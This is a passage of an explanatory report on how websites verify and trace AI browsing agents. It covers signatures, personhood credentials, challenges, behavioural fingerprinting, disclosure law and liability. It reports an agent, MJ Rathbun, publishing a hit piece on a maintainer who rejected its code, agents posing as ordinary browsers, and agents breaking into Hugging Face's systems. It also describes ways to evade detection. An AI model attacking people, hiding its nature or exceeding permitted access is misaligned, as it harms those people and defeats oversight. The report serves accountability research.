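An attacker who obtains a signed request may be able to reuse it. If the signature covers only the site's name and the key address, it works for any page and any type of request on that site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. Within that time, an attacker could use a signature made for looking up tickets to order them. Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, warned that the method might not be secure enough for identifying bots and proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection used to send it. The current draft works without this tie, which makes it easier for companies to adopt.

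Theft of the private key would be worse, because the thief could sign new requests. The vendor can delete the matching public key from its file, but sites may keep accepting the thief's signatures until their saved copies of the file expire, which takes up to a day in the draft's example.

A vendor with a bad reputation can also start again with a new key at a new address, so blocking an address achieves little unless the site is cautious with addresses it hasn't seen before.

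### Adoption so far

Web Bot Auth isn't a standard yet. A working group of the IETF, the body that sets many of the internet's technical standards, adopted its first draft in September 2026 and can still change it.

Several companies already use the method. OpenAI signs requests from the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, and Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel check them automatically, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore signs its requests by default, according to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*. Shopify offers higher request limits to bots that sign, according to the security company CHEQ.

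CHEQ also writes that Google started using the method in June 2026 to identify its bots and crawlers. But according to Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, the company signs only some of the requests from some of its AI agents, and it advises websites to keep checking IP addresses. A site therefore can't yet treat a missing signature as proof that a request made in the name of Google's agent is fake.

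Most agents still didn't sign their requests at the start of the year. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent did. It found no documentation that 21 of the agents disclosed by default that they were AI. Six agents gave websites browser names like Chrome's and connected from home or local IP addresses.

How much agent traffic is signed depends largely on a few companies. Newer figures in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) show that Meta and OpenAI together sent 89% of the agent requests that HUMAN counted in October 2026, and that Meta's Muse alone sent 59%. Even if OpenAI signed all its requests, they would make up at most about 30% of those HUMAN counted. Their share of all agent traffic would probably be lower, because HUMAN can count only the agents it recognizes.

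Signing is also harder for an agent that runs on its user's computer. If the vendor stored its private key there, the user could copy it and sign anything. The vendor would have to give each copy of the agent its own key, which makes users easier to track, or sign every request on its own servers. So signatures currently suit cloud agents best, although agents in a person's own browser are the hardest to identify from network data and browser fingerprints.

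The protocol has no central authority, but its use may still concentrate power. Many websites will let a company such as Cloudflare decide whom to trust. Cloudflare can drop a bot from its verified list for breaking its rules, or all of a company's bots for repeated violations. The bots' signatures would still be valid, but many sites might stop accepting them. A Cloudflare engineer also co-wrote the draft with a Google employee.

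### Personhood credentials

People could also be responsible for proving that they are human. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues proposed a digital credential that would let someone prove this to a website without revealing who they are.

An issuer, such as a government office or a company, gives each person at most one credential. It has to check people in a way that software can't easily fake, for example by examining passports in person or scanning eyes. The proposal assumes that AI systems can't pass as people offline and can't break the cryptography that protects the credentials.

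In a typical design, the person's phone creates a secret number s. The issuer adds a value derived from s to its list of valid credentials, without learning s itself. When the person opens an account on a website, the phone calculates a pseudonym:

pseudonym = F(s, website)

F is a function whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't know s. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the proof shows that s belongs to some credential on the issuer's list and that the phone calculated the pseudonym correctly.

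The same person always gets the same pseudonym on a given site, so someone banned from a forum can't return as a new person, and nobody can open a thousand accounts there with one credential. Different sites see unrelated pseudonyms for the same person. They can't connect these through the credential, even if they share records with the issuer, but they might still connect them through an email address, an IP address or a browser fingerprint.

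World, formerly Worldcoin, is the best-known attempt to build something similar. It scans people's irises with a device called the Orb and issues a World ID. In 2025 it opened in six US cities and began a trial with Tinder in Japan. The same year, Indonesia suspended its operations, and Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there. European Union law requires member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. These wallets hold official identity documents, but a government could use the same infrastructure to issue personhood credentials.

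### Lending, exclusion and control

A personhood credential can't stop its holder from using an agent. The person can open an account, prove their personhood and then let an agent control the browser. The website still receives a valid pseudonym. A fingerprint or face scan at each login would show that the owner was there when the session began, but not whether the owner or an agent controlled the browser afterward.

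Adler and colleagues count some of this as a benefit, because people could use their credentials to vouch for agents that act for them. The limit per person still applies. If a ticket site allows two tickets per credential, someone with fifty agents can buy only two, unless others lend them credentials.

Some people will hand over their credentials for money. News outlets reported a trade in Worldcoin credentials in China as early as 2023. The effect of such a trade depends on how many credentials an attacker needs. Flipping a poll with 52 fake responses, as in Westwood's estimate, would cost about $2.60. If people rented out credentials for $10 each, the same attack would cost over $500, which is still cheap. At that price, a spam campaign that needed a million accounts would cost $10 million. The scheme is therefore much better at preventing mass abuse than at keeping agents out of a small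 survey.

Some people can't get a credential because they have no passport or smartphone, live far from an issuer, or have an eye condition that prevents them from completing a scan. If 1% of a country's 50 million adults couldn't get one, a benefits website that required it would shut out 500,000 people. A behavioral detector that wrongly flags someone may accept them on the next visit, but a credential requirement would block people without one every time. The website would need to offer another way in, which attackers would also try to use.

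Whoever issues credentials gains power over people's access to websites. A government could refuse one to a dissident, and a company could start charging for them once enough sites required them. Several independent issuers would give people alternatives, but would also make it harder to limit each person to one account. Someone who enrolled with five issuers could open five accounts on any site that accepted them all, unless the issuers compared records, which would weaken privacy.

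### Testing whether a language model took part

Some websites want AI agents to visit but need to keep out scripted bots. Xu and Li proposed Proof-of-Agentness for these sites in October 2026. It checks for evidence that a language model interpreted information, chose an action or wrote a response during the visit. A company's signature doesn't show that a model was involved, since a simple script could also send signed requests.

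Their main method is a CAPTCHA in reverse. The website's software invents a set of facts, inserts them into a long written report and asks a question about it. The software can calculate the answer directly from the facts it made up, but the visitor has to understand the text to find it.

Xu and Li gave 100 of these challenges to eight language models and two scripts that searched for keywords or simple patterns. The models answered 772 of 800 correctly, or 96.5%, with individual scores from 85% to 100%. The scripts scored 21% and 4%. One correct answer is therefore some evidence of a model, but not strong evidence. If a site allowed five attempts and the results were independent, the better script would pass about 69% of the time (1 − 0.79⁵). If the site required three correct answers in a row, that script would pass only about 1% of the time, but the weakest model would fail almost 40%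 of the time. More sophisticated scripts might do better than these two.

Xu and Li didn't test people on the challenges. A person could presumably answer many of them, but not quickly. The typical report was about 820 words, which takes over three minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The models' median times were between 1.4 and 6.1 seconds. A short deadline would therefore keep out most people working without a model's help.

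A scripted bot can also call a language model only to answer the challenge and do everything else itself. An answer used 1,647 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, so if passing allowed the bot to make 1,000 requests, it would use fewer than two tokens per request. More frequent challenges would increase token use for attackers, but also for ordinary agents.

The other method is passive. Xu and Li trained four classifiers to sort visits to a shopping site into people, scripted bots and agents, using data such as page activity and timing. Their average accuracy was 95.8%. The researchers recorded 720 visits in all, but the accuracy comes from the 600 they used for testing:

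| Classifier | Correct, out of 600 | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 600 | None |
| XGBoost | 593 | 7 agent visits labeled as bots |
| Support vector machine | 554 | 46 bot visits labeled as agents |
| Logistic regression | 553 | 47 bot visits labeled as agents |

None of the classifiers mistook a person for software, but this is very weak evidence because the 24 human visits in the test came from only four of the study's twelve participants. A classifier that misjudged half of all people would still have about a 6% chance of judging all four correctly. The researchers did keep these four people out of the training data and tested each classifier on a shopping task it hadn't seen.

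Xu and Li also suggest combining the evidence into an "AgentScore" from 0 to 100. A visitor gets 100 for either passing a challenge or presenting a verified declaration, such as a Web Bot Auth signature. This seems inconsistent with their argument that a verified identity doesn't show that a model took part. A site that needs to distinguish the two cases would have to keep the results separate.

### What each method establishes

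None of these methods shows that a user has allowed an agent to do something. Many people give the agent their password, but then the website can't tell whether the password was shared or stolen, and the agent can do anything the user can. It is safer for the user to sign in and approve a limited permission, such as reading phone bills but not ordering a phone. Meunier and Major leave permissions out of Web Bot Auth. Payment companies are working on related systems for purchases, including two that Akamai names, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay.

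| Method | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Someone with a company's key signed the request | Which user sent the agent, and whether a model took part |
| Personhood credential | A person enrolled with the issuer and is using their one pseudonym on this site | Whether that person, an agent or a borrower is acting now |
| Proof-of-Agentness challenge | A language model probably helped with the answer | Whose agent it is, and what controls the rest of the visit |
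| User permission | An account holder approved certain actions | Whether the account belongs to a real and unique person |

A website may need more than one of these proofs. If a concert has a limit of two tickets per person, a personhood credential could enforce the limit, and a permission could show that the buyer had agreed to the price. A signature would identify the company to contact if the agent malfunctioned. But each extra proof gives the site more information it could use to recognize the buyer later.

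On a forum such as Moltbook, where people disputed whether agents posted on their own, even all four together would not settle the question. A verified person can give a signed agent permission to post and tell it exactly what to write, and the agent's model will still pass the challenge.

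## Tracing an agent's actions to a responsible party

Suppose a restaurant gets forty false reviews in one night, each describing a different case of food poisoning. To win compensation, the owner may have to establish that an agent wrote the reviews, which model or product it was, who operated it, and who is legally responsible for the damage. Evidence for one rarely establishes the next. Typing faster than a person can would point to an agent, but many products type that fast. Identifying the product would leave all its users as suspects. Even if the operator turned out to be a rival café, it might be unclear who is legally responsible if the café had only asked its agent to bring in more customers and the agent chose to post false reviews.

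### Recognizing the model

*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro et al., 2026) tested whether a website can tell which language model is operating a browser. The study gave 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and several small open ones, 600 questions to research on Wikipedia and 450 products to find on Amazon. All the models used the same agent software, Midscene.js, which shows the model screenshots and carries out the actions it chooses.

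A script logged clicks, key presses, scrolling and page changes. The researchers computed 41 features from these logs, such as the average pause between clicks, the depth of scrolling and the share of clicks that landed on links. They trained XGBoost on half of the tasks and tested it on a quarter. Its average F1 was between 73% and 79% on the four sets of tasks, where guessing would give about 7%. The paper's headline figure of 96% is the score for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set. The score for GLM-4.6V-Flash on one of the shopping sets was only 45%.

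The classifier did much worse when conditions changed:

| Difference between training and test data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 73–79% |
| Different set of tasks on the same site | 41–56% |
| Different site | 26–30% |
| Different agent software (six models, guessing gives 17%) | 10–21% |

In the last row, the researchers switched between Midscene.js and Browser Use. Training on examples from both brought F1 back to 74–81%. A website could therefore learn to recognize the models that visit it most, but it would need to collect labeled examples on its own pages of each model running in each common piece of agent software.

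Timing gave the classifier most of its information. Random delays between actions greatly weakened a classifier that was not retrained, but retraining on delayed visits restored most of the lost performance. A prompt that prescribed a standard way of browsing had a similar effect.

The classifier also needs a fairly long visit. Its average F1 was 27% after 10 events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100. F1 was about 97% when there were only two models to choose between, but it fell steadily as the researchers added the other twelve. A real website may receive visits from many more models, including some the classifier wasn't trained on. When the researchers left one model out of the training data and tested whether the classifier could flag it as unknown, the AUC was above 0.6 for most models. It was as low as 0.38 for Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to recognize when it was in the training data.

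None of the recordings came from people, because the researchers assumed that the website had already identified the visitor as an agent. A classifier that must choose among 14 models would assign one of them to a human visitor too, so its output is not evidence that the visitor was an agent.

### Recognizing the product

Kang and colleagues compared AI agents with people and with three traditional crawlers. They ran six agents 30 times each on a website they had built, and 30 people visited the same seven pages. On one page, a button appeared only when the pointer was over a panel, and on another, the button's label in the code didn't match its visible text.

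The classifier identified the visitor with 86% accuracy from the timing of requests, 82% from the request headers and 77% from the encrypted connection. It made no mistakes with behavioral features, but that test excluded the crawlers because they produced no events to record. Behavior was especially useful for telling apart the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents, whose network data were almost the same. The classifier never correctly identified Gemini's agent from its connection or headers alone.

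Three of the agents, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and the classifier still told them apart. Lugoloobi and colleagues had instead kept the software the same and changed the model. The two studies suggest that an agent's behavior reflects both its software and its model, and that a website would have trouble separating their effects. For example, Browser Use with a new model could look like an unfamiliar product.

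The perfect score is due in large part to the test site. Every run used the same prompt and the same pages, and the features included which pages the visitor had opened. Four of the agents skipped the last scenario in all 30 runs, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button that appeared on hovering. Those differences would identify an agent on this site but not in an online shop. The human visitors all used the researchers' laptop, so the network classifiers may partly have learned to recognize that laptop. Kang and colleagues didn't test new sites or new versions of the agents, and they expect accuracy to fall as agents change. The results from Wikipedia and Amazon suggest it could fall a lot.

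### From a product to its operator

Suppose a forum correctly works out that a threatening post came from GPT-5.4 running in Browser Use. Browser Use is open source, so anyone can download it without its developers knowing. OpenAI would have an account for whoever paid for the model, but the forum can't tell from its log which account that is.

A cloud agent is easier to trace because its vendor may have a record of each session. The forum can't tell on its own which of the product's many users was responsible for a post. The vendor could search its records for a session that submitted a post to that page at 14:03:07, and would probably find only one. But this works only if the vendor kept those records and either agrees to search them or a court orders it to. The account it finds might also have a false name and a stolen credit card. A Web Bot Auth signature would make the vendor's identity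 more certain, but it wouldn't remove any of these obstacles.

An agent's actions are easiest to trace when its vendor is also its operator and admits it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, announced on July 16, 2026, that AI agents had broken into its systems, and OpenAI reported five days later that the agents were its own.

### MJ Rathbun and the missing operator

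Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, using the GitHub account crabby-rathbun, submitted a small change meant to make the library faster. Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a person to be involved in new contributions and he had set this task aside for beginners, as he explains in his series of posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. On February 11 the agent published an article of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. It then linked to the article under the rejected change, according to Willison (2026).

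MJ Rathbun presented itself as an agent running on OpenClaw, the software behind many Moltbook accounts, so people could suspect it was an agent without using a classifier. But Shambaugh could not tell from this who had set it up.

Shambaugh asked the public for help analyzing the account's activity. A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract it from GitHub, and Shambaugh found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The article appeared eight hours into that stretch. The regular activity is good evidence of automation, but much weaker evidence that the agent chose to write the article, since the operator could have sent it an instruction at any point. The time of day did not help identify the operator either. Much of the agent's activity was replies to other people, so its timing probably reflected when users in the United States were awake.

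Shambaugh also appealed to the operator directly. He asked anyone claiming the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that the person controlled the account while letting them remain anonymous.

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the article. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, had its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator denied ordering the article or reading it before it was published, and claimed that most of their replies to the agent were five to ten words long. The operator also wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but probably left out a "not", since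 the sentence stands between two denials. No public log exists to confirm this.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the article, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. These are one person's estimates, and he was the article's target. They also don't settle how much blame the operator deserves if the agent did act without direction. The agent's personality came from a text file that described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down when it was right. Spelling mistakes in some lines suggest a human writer, while other lines read like a model's work. OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the most combative lines had been added.

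Several records could have settled more than the public evidence did:

| Record | Who probably had it | What it could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up and login details | GitHub | An email address or internet connection used by the operator |
| Requests to the models | Several AI companies | Parts of the agent's instructions and drafts |
| Earlier versions of the personality file | The operator | When each line appeared, and perhaps who added it |
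| Messages to the agent | The operator | Whether the operator ordered or approved the article |

The first two might have led to a name, but companies rarely give such records to a private person without a court order. The other two bear most directly on blame, but the operator could have altered them. Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and background but didn't publish them because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.

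A second wrong in the same affair was much easier to resolve. In its coverage of the story, the news site Ars Technica attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Readers knew whom to complain to, the site admitted the error, and the reporter apologized and took responsibility.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon knew that the agent it wanted to keep out of its store was Perplexity's. The companies' dispute is about whether an agent acting for a customer may shop there without identifying itself as an agent.

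Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can sign in to a customer's Amazon account, search for products and buy them. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow this. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to put a name in the assistant's user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognize and block it. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of disguising the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

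Amazon argues that a store's owner decides who may enter its password-protected pages, and that a customer can't grant that permission for the owner. Perplexity replies that the assistant enters with the customer's authority, much as any browser does. Perplexity has also accused Amazon of trying to protect its own AI tools and to "bombard" shoppers with advertising, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026).

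On March 9, 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, finding that Perplexity's assistant probably lacked authorization regardless of what its users had agreed to, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put the order on hold eight days later. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026) reported that the judges seemed skeptical of Perplexity's comparison with ordinary browsers at the hearing in June. But on August 4 the judges ruled for Perplexity and canceled the injunction.

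The appeals court reasoned that the customer, helped by Perplexity's tool, is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the opinion, in which the court describes how the customer's computer sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back. The court treated this as a sign that the assistant can't act wholly on its own. The same facts could support the opposite conclusion, since Perplexity's servers work out each step the browser takes.

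The Software & Information Industry Association, an industry group, raised a similar objection in supporting Amazon's request for a rehearing. It argued that the court had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control and that the ruling "creates profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The group uses "operator" to mean Perplexity, which runs the tool, not the customer who sets the agent to work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* notes that civil-liberties groups including the ACLU had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws.

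The court refused a rehearing on September 10, but the case continues. By September 21 Amazon had filed an amended complaint, which accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had also blocked Meta's agent Muse from its store by then.

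The ruling concerns a preliminary order under two hacking laws, and the judges limited it to the facts before them, as Retail Insight Network reports. It doesn't give agents a right to hide, but it will make it harder for websites in the Ninth Circuit's territory to use those laws against the maker of an agent like Comet's. Sites can still try to detect and block such agents, as Amazon did with Muse.

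### What disclosure laws require

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. Providers are those who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and supply it under their own name. This duty is narrower than the summary in Forkast's *What Is Agent Compliance*, which says that agents that interact with people must disclose that they are AI. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which the duty applies, and it does not exempt open-source systems.

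An agent that chats with forum members probably falls under this duty. One that only opens pages, compares prices and fills in a form probably doesn't, because it interacts with a website's software rather than a person. The text gives a shop no right to know that its visitor is an agent.

Article 50 also requires some users of AI systems to label AI-written text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. But the Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities from these duties, so a hobbyist whose agent runs a blog might not have to label its articles.

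California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, binds whoever uses the bot. As enacted, it prohibits using a bot to interact online with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, but only if the user also means to deceive them about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A user who clearly discloses that the account is a bot isn't liable. An operator whose agent poses as a satisfied customer to praise the operator's product could break this law. An operator whose agent buys a keyboard without disclosing that it's a bot almost certainly doesn't, and neither would one whose agent pretends to be a person in order to argue about films.

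Most disclosure by browsing agents therefore depends on their makers. The AI Agent Index found that most agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default. This suggests that many makers don't prioritize disclosure, although an agent might disclose what it is even if its documentation doesn't mention it.

Both laws require someone to disclose that a machine is involved, but not who operates it, so even full compliance would leave the operator unknown. MJ Rathbun had already disclosed as much as either law would require.

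### Agent IDs and activity logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes closing this gap by giving agents identifiers that lead to a person, monitoring some of their activity as it happens, and keeping logs for later investigation.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more detailed scheme that came out of a workshop in August 2026. An agent's principal, the person or company it acts for, would register the agent, and the registry would give it a pseudonymous identifier to show to websites. Like a license plate, the identifier would mean little by itself, but someone whom the agent had harmed could ask the registry to trace it to the principal. The agent could also have a profile listing its model, the model's provider and the agent's permissions.

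Websites would require more information when more was at stake. A news site might ignore the identifier, a forum might check only that one exists, and a bank might ask for the principal's identity. The scheme also has to tell copies of an agent apart. If an operator makes fifty copies of a registered agent and one commits fraud, the registry needs to show which copy did it and what that copy had permission to do.

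The main objection to tracing agents is privacy. People may use agents to look for a new job, a divorce lawyer or treatment for an illness, and a registry that can link an agent to the person it acts for could help expose these searches. A thief could steal the records, or a government could demand them. Anonymous critics who had harmed nobody would still have reason to worry.

Hadfield and colleagues reply that websites would normally see only the pseudonym and that checking it would be optional. They say a neutral third party could store the sensitive records and release them only through a legal process after an agent had caused harm. This addresses the worry about websites better than the worry about governments, because an oppressive government would also use a legal process to get the records. A personhood credential protects its holder better because even the issuer can't connect a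 pseudonym to a person, but that also means an injured party can't use it to find the person responsible.

Voluntary registration would also miss the operators who cause the most concern. An operator who split an agent's work among several companies so that none could see all of it would be unlikely to register the agent. Registration would work against such operators only if many websites turned unregistered agents away, which would require recognizing the ones that pass for people. The identifier would then depend on the behavioral detection it was meant to make less important.

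Some lawmakers want to require that agents be linked to a person. In June 2026, US senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, which would let users of very large platforms choose an approved agent provider. Paubox's *Senate bill would create FTC-vetted registry for AI agent providers* says that the act would require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity. Because the draft offers access to platforms in return, it would mostly reach providers who want their agents to be recognized.

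Once someone has found the operator, logs would help them work out what happened. A useful log of the MJ Rathbun affair would have recorded each message from the operator, each change to the personality file, the model in use and each action on GitHub, with times. An investigator could then have seen whether an instruction came before the article.

An operator could rewrite such a log afterward, but a simple method can reveal this. The software adds a short code to each entry, calculated from the entry itself and the code before it:

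codeₙ = H(codeₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. It is practically impossible to find another text with the same code. Changing one old entry changes every code after it. If the software sent the latest code to an outside party each day, the operator could no longer alter entries from earlier days without detection. The method can't reveal messages that the software never logged, or an operator who ran a different program.

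Detailed logs pose a greater privacy risk than identifiers do, since they may contain passwords, medical questions and other people's messages. The operator could give outsiders only the codes, which would reveal almost nothing, and keep the full log private unless a court later asked for the entries.

### Who answers for the harm

Courts can't treat an agent as the responsible party under current law, so they must choose among people and companies. Since January 2026, defendants in California who developed, modified or used an AI system have not been able to argue in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. In a case like MJ Rathbun's, the operator might say that nobody could have expected a coding agent to attack a volunteer. Shambaugh's lawyer could point to the written instructions for the agent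 to push back and hold its ground.

Hadfield and colleagues also discuss making agents legal persons that others could sue. They note proposals in Argentina and Delaware for companies run by agents. But an agent with no money can't pay damages, and an operator might use such an agent to avoid liability. Hadfield and colleagues point out that existing law on liability, property and corporations may be enough.

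Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* compares three ways to deal with harm caused by AI agents. The "stick" is ordinary liability, where the injured person sues whoever was at fault. The "carrot" protects companies from such suits if they take agreed precautions. The "net" is a fund that compensates people without anyone having to prove fault.

These approaches depend on tracing to very different degrees. The restaurant owner with forty false reviews can't sue an operator nobody can find, and protecting companies from suits would leave the owner with even fewer people to sue. A fund could pay the owner without identifying the operator, but it would still need evidence that an agent had written the reviews, or people would claim for harm that human rivals had done. If every agent provider had to pay into the fund, careful operators would cover the costs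 of the ones who stayed hidden.
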